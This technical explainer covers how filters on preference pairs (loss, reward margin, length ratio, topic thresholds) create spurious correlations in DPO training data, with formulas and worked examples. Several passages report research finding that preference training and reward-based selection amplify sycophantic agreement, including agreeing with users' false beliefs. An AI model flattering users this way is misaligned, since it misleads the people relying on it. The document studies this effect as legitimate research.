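# Spurious correlations introduced by filtering preference data

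## Preference data, filters and spurious correlations

Preference data are records of choices between answers. Developers use them late in training, after a language model has learned from a large body of text and from example answers, to make its responses more helpful, accurate and safe. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The labels come from a human annotator, another language model acting as a judge, or a rule of thumb, such as the assumption that a large model answers better than a small one.

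For example, a prompt might ask whether cooked rice can be frozen. One response says only "yes", and the other adds that the rice should be cooled quickly first. An annotator marks the second as chosen, probably because of the advice. The pair doesn't record that reason, so a model trained on it could just as easily learn to prefer longer answers.

Developers rarely train on every pair they have. They apply a filter that splits the pool of available pairs into a kept set and a removed set. The keep fraction is the share of pairs kept. The filter's criterion may be a model's training loss on the pair, the perplexity of a response (the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives its tokens, which is low for predictable text), the gap between two quality scores, agreement among annotators, or a simple rule about length or topic. Developers choose these criteria to improve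 the data, but any of them can also change the length, style, topic or human sources of the remaining pairs, and can make the label correlate with a feature unrelated to quality.

### How a pair trains a model

Most training methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that only the difference between two rewards decides the odds:

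$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward margin of a pair is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The chosen response wins 50% of the time at a margin of 0 and 88% of the time at a margin of 2. A reward model is a network that learns $r$. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at 0, and 2.13 at −2, where the model ranks the rejected response higher.

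In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They compared the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage. If a model maximises reward while paying a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference, then the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left, for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

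$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, a score computed from the language model itself, and their difference is the implicit reward margin. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to their labels. A mislabelled pair therefore gets a large weight for as long as the model's ranking contradicts the wrong label.

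Length affects the result of this formula even when the data has no length bias. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If training has raised the log probability of every token by 0.01 over the reference, a 300-token response has a log ratio of 3 and a 100-token response has a log ratio of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the longer one leads by 0.2 only because it is longer. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, divides each log ratio by the number of tokens, which brings the margin in this example to zero. Anyone who filters on implicit reward margins needs to know whether they were divided by length in this way.

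### Where filters enter, and why

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak et al., 2024) describes every selection method as a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. Developers can make such decisions at four points in a preference pipeline. They choose prompts, for instance by dropping unwanted topics or questions that also occur in test sets. They choose responses when they generate several for a prompt and pair up two. They choose among finished pairs, and they clean labels by removing pairs whose label looks wrong or reversing the label. The choice of responses is easy to overlook because it removes no finished pairs, but a developer who samples twelve responses and pairs the best with the worst discards the other ten.

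Preference data is most often filtered to remove noise. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) introduces UltraMix, a mixture of preference datasets that leaves out pairs whose chosen response gets a lower reward than the rejected one. Skipping this reward check made the trained model worse, though filtering by quality and task generally improved results more than the reward check did on its own.

Cost is another motive for filtering, and more pairs do not always improve a model. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI reports that its models' scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. Albalak and colleagues point out that data-labelling companies also commonly filter their data before delivery, and document little of this filtering beyond general notions of quality and diversity.

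### Filters in current recipes

Three more reports give enough detail for a comparison: *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Liquid AI; *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research consortium; and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative.

| Recipe | How it forms a pair | What it removes | What it does about length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Large model's response against small model's, or a judge's preferred response against its worst-scored | Irrelevant topics; prompts that overlap with test sets | Limits the length difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs |
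| *LFM2 Technical Report* | Highest- against lowest-scored by a jury of models | Low-scoring pairs; undesirable behaviour; samples too long for the context | Uses length-normalised training losses |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Highest- against lowest-scored by one judge model | Safety pairs whose best score is 3 or less out of 5, or whose two scores are equal | Drops pairs whose token lengths differ by a ratio above 1.5 |
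| *Apertus 1.5* | Highest- against lowest-scored, from a pool of 24 models | Prompts that overlap with test sets; samples over 3,600 tokens | Uses length-normalised DPO for its 70B model |

Filters in such recipes can keep a large fraction of the data. Liquid AI began with about a million conversations and ended with about 700,000. The stronger selection happens earlier, when the developer takes the responses that a judge scored highest and lowest. The wide contrast between them is deliberate. The Allen Institute found that its judged pairs helped little until it made sure that some responses came from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

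The method used to form preference pairs can teach a model unintended traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the Olmo 3 preference data into 125,000 pairs that each contain a large model's response and a small model's response, 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. In the 7B model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after training on only the large-against-small pairs.

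Some developers no longer keep a fixed pool. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the model in training writes two fresh responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. The Apertus developers also use online DPO. They pair the best and worst of twelve fresh responses for their 8B model, and of eight for their 70B model. These developers have no stored pairs to filter beforehand, but they still filter prompts, and responses are selected at every training step.

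### Length as a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for the preference, and may not predict it elsewhere. Length is the standard example, although longer answers often do contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from information, using GPT-4 to write and judge the answers. Detailed answers beat GPT-4's ordinary answers, and concise ones lost to them. But an answer repeated three times, which adds length without information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with unrelated details also lost. In these tests, length helped mainly through the information that came with it, so length becomes spurious to the extent that a model learns to write more without adding information.

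Much of the correlation between length and label exists before any filtering. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured two datasets with human labels. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, a difference of 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Models trained on these data with DPO nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. The size of a correlation in a dataset is thus a poor guide to the size of its effect. The effect also depends on training settings, as answers grew longer when $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, was smaller.

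AI labels can bring a far larger length gap, meaning the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 data, the gap was at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 in a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model's response against a small model's. *Olmo 3* attributes the first figure to judges that favour long responses and the second to large models, which write more. The institute's 100-token limit on the gap made the trained model more concise but lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME. After later reinforcement learning, though, the model trained on length-limited pairs performed better than the one trained without the limit.

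Measuring the same quantity before and after filtering separates what the filter adds from what was already in the data. If the chosen response is the longer one in 55% of the pool and 67% of the kept set, annotators or judges account for the 55%. The other 12 points are a selection shift, a difference between the kept set and the pool that the filter caused, provided that they exceed what chance would produce in a random subset of the same size (the random control). A filter can create such a shift even if its criterion doesn't include length, because selecting on any score also selects on whatever correlates with that score.

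### Three ways a filter can change the data

A filter can change how common a property is among the preference pairs. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) tests a strict filter that keeps a pair only when several evaluators agree. The filter kept 1,871 of 54,236 candidates, and the median length fell from 219 to 201. A random subset of the same size had a median of 213, so about a third of the drop could have come from random sampling. The kept set was also less varied, covering 184 of the pool's 200 clusters of similar content. The random subset covered 187, so small size alone explains most of that loss. These figures don't show whether chosen responses became longer or shorter than rejected ones.

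A filter can change how a feature relates to the label even while every overall average stays the same. For the preference data used to train Olmo 3's reasoning model, the Allen Institute removed pairs whose chosen response failed a model identity check, designed to catch mentions of other developers. It left the rejected responses unfiltered, on the view that a flawed rejected response may provide useful contrast. In the remaining pairs, a mention that the check would catch can therefore appear only in a rejected response. When the mention is a model's claim to be another company's product, the developer wants the model to learn to avoid it. But if such a check also caught accurate answers to questions about other companies, a company's name alone would start to count against a response.

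A filter can also remove every example of one kind. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 pairs includes 40 whose prompts call for a one-word answer, and in each of these a correct single word is preferred to a wrong paragraph. A rule that drops every pair whose responses differ in length by a factor of more than 1.5 removes all 40. The rule is meant to reduce length bias and may do so over the other 960 pairs, but it deletes the dataset's clearest evidence that a short answer can be preferred. Losing 4% of the pairs would barely change averages over the whole dataset, but it would be obvious in a count for each kind of prompt.

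### Length-controlled win rate

Benchmarks can share the bias of the training data. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to that of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval computes it over 805 instructions with a GPT-4 model as judge, and the judge's taste for length inflates the result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

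$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in the length difference has less effect. Setting $\Delta$ to zero removes the middle term, and the average of the resulting predictions is the length-controlled win rate.

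The researchers tested the correction by instructing one GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed. Its ordinary win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

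The correction adjusts only for length, so a filter that favours bulleted lists or a confident tone can still raise the score. The correction may also remove some credit that a longer answer earned through its content. Hu and colleagues preferred to compare each response with a reference answer of similar length. By that measure, DPO still improved the models they tested, but by less than it did on the ordinary win rate.

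## How selecting on a score creates a correlation

A filter causes a selection shift by keeping some kinds of preference pairs more often than others. The same calculation gives the size of the shift whether the filter selects on loss, perplexity or reward margin.

### The keep-rate identity

Let $F$ mean that a pair has some feature, and $K$ that the filter keeps the pair. The share of the pool with both properties equals $P(F)\,P(K \mid F)$, and it also equals $P(K)\,P(F \mid K)$. Equating the two and dividing by $P(K)$ gives

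$$P(F \mid K) = P(F)\cdot\frac{P(K \mid F)}{P(K)}$$

A feature's frequency in the kept set equals its frequency in the pool times the keep rate among pairs with the feature, divided by the overall keep rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs have a bulleted list in the chosen response, and a filter keeps 240 of those 300 and 260 of the other 700. The keep rate is 80% for pairs with a list and 50% overall, so the share of pairs with a list rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 48%.

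The filter leaves a feature's frequency unchanged only if it keeps examples with that feature at the same rate as examples overall. Discarding 90% of the pool at random does this, apart from chance variation. A lenient filter can't make any feature much more common, because no keep rate exceeds 100%. If the filter keeps 90% of the pool, a feature's frequency can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But the same filter can remove a rare feature completely, as the rule on length ratios did with one-word answers.

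A feature can also include the label. If $F$ is "the chosen response is the longer one", a change in its frequency is a change in how well length predicts the label. Dividing the identity for $F$ by the identity for its opposite shows that the odds of the feature in the kept set equal its odds in the pool times the ratio of the two keep rates. For the share of pairs whose chosen response is longer to rise from 55% to 67%, as in the earlier example, the filter must keep those pairs about 1.66 times as often as the others.

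*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a case of this identity to model bias in text classification data. In the model, half of the examples that contain a certain word have label 1 and half have label 0. A data collector rejects each label-0 example with probability $r$ and keeps all the rest. The keep rate for the word is $(2-r)/2$, so the share with label 1 becomes $1/(2-r)$, which is 67% when $r$ is one half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate of this share more precise but doesn't change the share.

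Some methods change the weight of responses without a hard cut. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the matching result for training against a reward. If selection gives each response a weight $w$, the average of any property $g$ shifts by

$$E_{\text{selected}}[g] - E[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g, w)}{E[w]}$$

If kept items have weight 1 and removed items have weight 0, this reduces to the keep-rate identity. For choosing the best of $N$ responses, the weight is $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of responses to the same prompt with an equal or lower reward.

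Pairing the best response with the worst uses reward to select both the chosen and the rejected response. Suppose a flattering opening occurs in 20% of responses in the top tenth by reward and in 8.9% of the rest, or 10% overall. The best of twelve responses comes from the top tenth 72% of the time, so about 17% of chosen responses have the flattering opening. The worst of twelve almost never comes from the top tenth, so only about 9% of rejected responses have it, and the opening therefore predicts the label.

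### When the score depends on the feature

The simplest reason for a keep rate to vary with a feature is that the score varies with it. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement with a user's false belief on a nontrivial fraction of benchmark prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on responses selected by a reward model tended to amplify sycophancy while suppressing some other misaligned behaviours.

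*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines an analogous case in pretraining text, where classifiers score web documents by their resemblance to a high-quality reference set. The scores had a length bias, which persisted after the researchers dropped long documents from the reference set. It disappeared only when they also matched the low-quality training examples to the shorter lengths. The bias came from the difference between the two sets, so inspecting the high-quality set alone would not have explained it.

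Such a dependence may not show up in average scores. Suppose that half the pairs in a pool have a feature, and that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups but a standard deviation of 1.5 with the feature and 1 without it. A cut-off of 1.5 keeps 15.9% of pairs with the feature and 6.7% of the others, so the feature's share rises from 50% to 70%. The change depends on how much of each group scores above the cut-off, which a strict filter sets far into the tail.

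### Berkson's paradox and collider bias

Selection can also link two properties that were independent. Price and Wharton (2023), in *Why Entanglement?*, describe a hospital ward that admits only patients with symptoms caused by one of two rare viruses. Every patient on the ward who doesn't have virus A must have virus B. The two infections therefore look like alternatives, although in the general population catching one doesn't change the chance of catching the other. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described this error in 1946, and it is now called Berkson's paradox. The economist A. C. Pigou had noticed it by 1911.

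The paradox is also known as collider bias, a name that comes from causal diagrams. In these diagrams an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and a collider is a variable that two arrows point to. When a filter scores pairs, the score is a collider because arrows run to it from both the quality gap (the chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's) and the length gap. A third arrow runs from the score to the decision to keep the pair. Elwert and Segarra (2020) state in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* that a path through a collider carries no association until someone conditions on the collider or on one of its effects. Looking only at kept pairs conditions on an effect of the score, which opens the path between the quality gap and the length gap.

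If a pair passes a strict cut-off even though its chosen response is the shorter one, its quality gap must be large, because length did not help it pass. A pair whose chosen response is much longer can pass with a modest quality gap.

Selecting on a score can correlate two properties even if neither affects the score directly. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, note that this can happen when a separate cause of each property influences selection. For example, a prompt's topic might affect both the length gap and the score, while an annotator's care affects both the accuracy of the label and the score. Selecting on the score can then correlate the length gap with label accuracy. The relation doesn't have to be causal either. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) points out that the same effect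 arises between quantities linked only by logic or arithmetic, which includes a score calculated from two measurements by a formula.

### A worked example

Let the quality gap $Q$ and the length gap $L$ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scorer computes $S = Q + 0.5L$, and the filter keeps the top 10% of pairs by $S$. The average quality gap in a real pool would usually be positive, but adding a constant to $Q$ would only shift the cut-off by that constant.

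The variance of $S$ is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, so its standard deviation is 1.118. Dividing $S$ by 1.118 gives a standardised score $Z$, which has correlation $a = 1/1.118 = 0.894$ with $Q$ and $b = 0.5/1.118 = 0.447$ with $L$.

The top 10% of a normal distribution begins at $z_0 = 1.282$. With $\phi$ for the height of the normal curve and $\Phi$ for the area to the left of a point, the average of $Z$ above the cut-off is

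$$\lambda = \frac{\phi(z_0)}{1-\Phi(z_0)} = \frac{0.1755}{0.10} = 1.755$$

Since $L$ equals $bZ$ plus a remainder independent of $Z$, the mean length gap in the kept set is $b\lambda = 0.447 \times 1.755 = 0.78$ standard deviations. For pairs with score $z$, $L$ has mean $0.447z$ and standard deviation 0.894. The chance that the chosen response is longer is therefore $\Phi(0.5z)$, which averages 80% over the kept scores.

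For the correlation, Elwert and Segarra use a result on truncated normal distributions. The variance of $Z$ falls from 1 to $1-\psi$, where $\psi = \lambda(\lambda - z_0) = 0.831$. The variances and covariance of $Q$ and $L$ in the kept set follow:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = 1 - a^2\psi = 0.335, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(L) = 1 - b^2\psi = 0.834, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Q,L) = -ab\psi = -0.332$$

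The correlation is $-0.332/\sqrt{0.335 \times 0.834} = -0.63$. Repeating the steps for cut-offs of 0 and −1.282 gives the results for keep fractions of 50% and 90%.

| Keep fraction | Mean length gap (standard deviations) | Chosen response is longer | Correlation of $Q$ and $L$ | Keep rate if chosen is longer | Keep rate if chosen is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (pool) | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
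| 90% | 0.09 | 53% | −0.14 | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 65% | −0.39 | 65% | 35% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 80% | −0.63 | 16% | 4% |

The last two columns connect the example to the identity. At a keep fraction of 10%, for instance, 0.5 × 16.1% / 10% gives the 80%.

The positive mean and the negative correlation are separate effects. The positive mean makes length predict the label, because the chosen response is now usually the longer one. The negative correlation means that pairs with larger length gaps tend to have smaller quality gaps. In the top 10%, pairs with a length gap of +1 have an average quality gap of 1.5, compared with 2.3 for pairs with a length gap of −1.

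A filter can make $Q$ and $L$ correlated without changing the mean length gap. Suppose it keeps the middle 50% of pairs by $S$, as a developer might do to avoid pairs that look too easy or too hard. The correlation of $Q$ and $L$ falls to −0.67, lower than in the top 10%, because the kept scores lie in a narrower range. By symmetry, the mean length gap stays at 0 and the chosen response is still longer in half of the pairs, so a check of average length would not detect the correlation.

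Much of the correlation appears after fairly little filtering. Elwert and Segarra calculate that $\psi$, which cannot exceed 1, passes 0.5 once a filter has removed about 29% of the data. Adding random error to the score, with the same variance as $Q$, weakens the correlation in the top 10% from −0.63 to −0.24. This noise affects the length shift less, and the chosen response is still longer in 73% of kept pairs. Real length gaps and scores aren't exactly normal, so these figures indicate only direction and rough size, and measuring the shift requires an audit of the actual data.

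### One threshold for several topics

Score distributions often differ by topic. Suppose a pool has 10,000 pairs from three topics. Scores within each topic are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 7 for advice, 6 for code and 4 for poetry. The filter keeps every pair that scores at least 6.5.

| Topic | Pairs in pool | Share of pool | Keep rate | Pairs kept | Share of kept set | Chosen response is longer |
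|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 4,000 | 40% | 69.1% | 2,766 | 68.9% | 60% |
| Code | 4,000 | 40% | 30.9% | 1,234 | 30.8% | 50% |
| Poetry | 2,000 | 20% | 0.6% | 12 | 0.3% | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 40.1% | 4,012 | 100% | 50% in pool, 57% in kept set |

The filter removes almost all the poetry pairs. They may be worse, or the scorer may give poems lower scores regardless of quality, and the threshold has the same effect in both cases. Keeping the top 40% within each topic would leave the topic shares unchanged.

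In the last column, the score is unrelated to length within each topic, so the filter doesn't favour longer chosen responses in any of them. The share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer still rises from 50% to 57% across the whole set, because the filter removed the topic in which annotators most often preferred the shorter response.

A threshold that works for one scorer may not work for another, even if the two rank documents similarly. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares three models that score multilingual pretraining documents. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83, but the same numerical threshold kept different amounts of data with each model. This evidence concerns differences between scorers and comes from web text, so it supports only part of the example.

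### When selection weakens a correlation

Griffith and colleagues stress that selection can create, weaken, strengthen or reverse an association. For two yes-or-no properties, the keep-rate identity shows which will happen. Write $k_{11}$ for the keep rate of pairs with both properties, $k_{00}$ for pairs with neither, and $k_{10}$ and $k_{01}$ for pairs with only one. The odds ratio, which is 1 when the properties are unrelated and above 1 when they tend to occur together, changes as follows:

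$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \text{OR}_{\text{pool}} \times \frac{k_{11}\,k_{00}}{k_{10}\,k_{01}}$$

Suppose a filter keeps 10% of pairs with neither property and 20% of pairs with exactly one. Each property alone doubles the keep rate, so if the filter keeps 40% of pairs with both, the effects multiply and the odds ratio between the properties doesn't change. If it keeps only 30% of pairs with both, the odds ratio falls by a quarter, and if it keeps 60%, the odds ratio rises by half. A positive association in the pool therefore weakens when the keep rate for pairs with both properties is lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

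The same happens in the normal example if better responses already tend to be longer. If $Q$ and $L$ have a correlation of 0.5 in the pool, selecting on $Q + 0.5L$ lowers it to 0.37 at a keep fraction of 90%, to 0.09 at 50%, and to −0.25 at 10%. The lower correlation does not indicate less length bias, since the mean length of the top 10% is 1.33 standard deviations above the pool mean, compared with 0.78 when $Q$ and $L$ were independent.

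A filter weakens the link between length and the label only if it keeps pairs with a longer chosen response less often than other pairs. If the longer-chosen pairs make up 65% of the pool, the filter must keep the others 1.86 times as often to produce an even split.

Individual words often predict the label in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues found a filter that weakened many of these links. They took the examples that an earlier method had marked as ambiguous, balanced the labels, and compared them with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words predicted the label in the ambiguous set. This result concerns classification. The researchers also warn that when a word almost always comes with one label, such a filter could remove nearly every example containing it, leaving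 little chance to learn the word's proper use.

### Selection effects in trained language models

The most direct work on this mechanism in language models is a series of papers by the independent researcher Emily McMilin. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) starts from Wikipedia biographies. A person's gender doesn't depend on their year of birth, but both affect access to the resources and recognition that lead to a biography, so the two should be related among people who have one. McMilin tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words, on sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". The probability of a female pronoun rose with the year, with a correlation above 0.75 in both models.

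A second test used the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa's training data included web pages linked from Reddit, while BERT's did not. The relation between forum name and predicted gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa, as would be expected if selection caused it. But the two models differ in other ways, and McMilin acknowledges that some forum names are not gender-neutral to begin with.

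*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) explains why a model can't discount the effect as a person might. Someone who knows both Wikipedia and the wider world can see that the link between date and gender is specific to Wikipedia. A model trained only on selected text has no unselected data to compare it with, so it learns the link as a general fact.

*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022), later revised to include newer models, reports tests on models from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. The correlations varied little across a thousandfold range in model size. Later training stages, including training on human preferences, appeared to matter most. The correlations also depended on whether the sentence determined the pronoun. When a doctor told "the man" that ___ would be at risk without a vaccination, changing the date moved RoBERTa-large's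 pronoun probabilities by 0.1 percentage points. With "someone" in place of "the man", they moved by 16.4 points.

These results fit the collider account but do not establish it, because McMilin inferred the selection process and could not observe it. Older texts also used "he" for people of unspecified gender, which could produce the same trend without any selection of people. A developer who filters preference pairs, however, knows the filter's rule and, if they stored the removed pairs, can compare them with the kept ones to find the keep rate for any measurable feature.

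## Choosing pairs by loss or difficulty

A filter can score preference pairs by a model's training loss on them. The DPO loss is low when the model already favors the chosen response by a wide margin. Researchers call low-loss pairs easy and high-loss pairs difficult, and they disagree about which to keep. One method keeps the easiest half of the pool and another keeps the most difficult tenth, although both rank pairs by essentially the same quantity.

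### Two opposite rules

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, proposed Selective DPO, which keeps easy pairs. It has three steps:

1. Split the pool into two random halves and train a model with DPO on each half. Two more random splits bring the total to six models. Gao and colleagues call these reference models, but they are separate from the frozen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO formula.
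2. Compute the loss on each pair under the three models that did not train on it, and average the three values.
3. Sort the pairs by average loss, keep the lowest 50%, and train a new model on them with DPO, from easiest to most difficult.

The scores come from held-out pairs because a model can memorise a pair it trained on, which lowers the loss however difficult the pair is. To check whether difficulty is a stable property, the researchers recorded when models learned to rank each of 300 held-out pairs reliably. The order was similar across 40 runs covering four models and different training subsets. Held-out loss, which takes much less compute to measure, correlated at 0.92 or higher with the average learning time.

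Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep difficult pairs. Their method needs no new models for scoring:

1. Take an existing DPO-trained model and the checkpoint from which its DPO training started. The main experiments used two such versions of Llama 3 8B.
2. Compute the implicit reward margin of every pair, which Qi and colleagues call the gap.
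3. Sort the pairs by gap and keep the 10% with the smallest values. The kept pairs can then train a different model.

Qi and colleagues favour pairs with small margins because the DPO gradient gives them more weight. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.12 at a margin of 2.

However, the method sorts by the signed gap rather than its absolute value, so it first keeps the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the scoring model most strongly contradicts the label. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference. If the scoring model contradicts the label on more than 10% of the pool, every kept pair has a negative gap. The kept set can therefore mix subtle comparisons with labelling errors.

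"Difficult" means different things in other recipes. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models that read text from images, cites Selective DPO to justify dropping pairs in which both responses are poor, but such pairs do not necessarily have a high loss. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) reduces about 600,000 mathematical solutions to about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution is moderately wrong. Comparing difficulty filters therefore requires first checking what each one measures.

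### Gains and costs of keeping easy pairs

Gao and colleagues tested Selective DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs built from automatic scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% with Selective DPO, and that of Llama-3-8B rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. The length-controlled win rates rose less, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. Correcting for length thus removes roughly 30% of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses and suggest that bias in the data may be the cause.

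*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reran Selective DPO independently, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and found a larger length effect. For Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the ordinary win rate from 16.77% to 30.43%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.37% to 8.85%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller rise in the ordinary rate, while both rates rose for Qwen-2.5-7B. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama, Selective DPO had a win rate of 1.12%, compared with 20.25% for DPO, a gap wide enough to suggest a failed training run. The gain after length correction therefore seems to depend on the model, the judge and the training settings.

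The clearest cost was in mathematics. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level word problems, and Gao and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO, 50% kept | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.71% | 30.40% | 14.48% | −15.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.57% | 54.81% | 48.75% | −6.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.43% | 82.79% | 80.44% | −2.35 |
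| Gemma-2-9B | 41.93% | 44.43% | 43.67% | −0.76 |

Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral-7B's accuracy back to 28.58%. The larger set had only a fifth more data, so the content of the added pairs probably mattered more than their number.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. The filter removed difficult mathematical examples, and the trained model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that did not match the benchmark's strict answer format. They did not measure how much each contributed. Regrading the same answers without the format requirement would show how much of the drop came from a change in style rather than a loss of mathematical skill.

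The study compares Selective DPO with training on the full pool but not with training on a random half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later ran a partly comparable test in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), training Llama-3.1-8B on a random 64% of their UltraFeedback training pairs. The resulting model's win rate on AlpacaEval against the model before DPO was 75.9%, compared with 78.4% for the full training set. Discarding data at random did not help there, so the smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain Selective DPO's gains.

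### What easy and difficult pairs contain

Difficult pairs may hurt training because some are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a 7,000-pair dataset from the company Argilla, and performance still dropped. This suggests that most of those labels were correct, but it doesn't rule out a harmful minority of errors, because the reversal also made every correct label wrong. Mixing random pairs into each batch and changing the learning rate did not help either.

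The researchers concluded that difficult pairs are beyond what a model of a given size can learn. In tests with Qwen-2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. Filtering tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that would help a larger one.

Gao and colleagues also compared length and reward margin across easy, medium and difficult pairs. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative margins under an external reward model and GPT-4. They call these trends statistically insignificant because the distributions overlap substantially. The overlap makes length a poor guide to the difficulty of a single pair, but selecting pairs by difficulty could still change how often the chosen response is the longer one. In the worked example of the previous section, the kept and removed halves also overlapped heavily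 in length gap, yet the chosen response was the longer one noticeably more often after filtering. The share of pairs with a longer chosen response before and after Selective DPO would be more informative than the overlap.

If difficult pairs have longer responses, the kept half should have slightly shorter ones, yet the trained models wrote longer answers. Both can be true because a model learns to prefer length from the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, and that difference can grow even as both become shorter.

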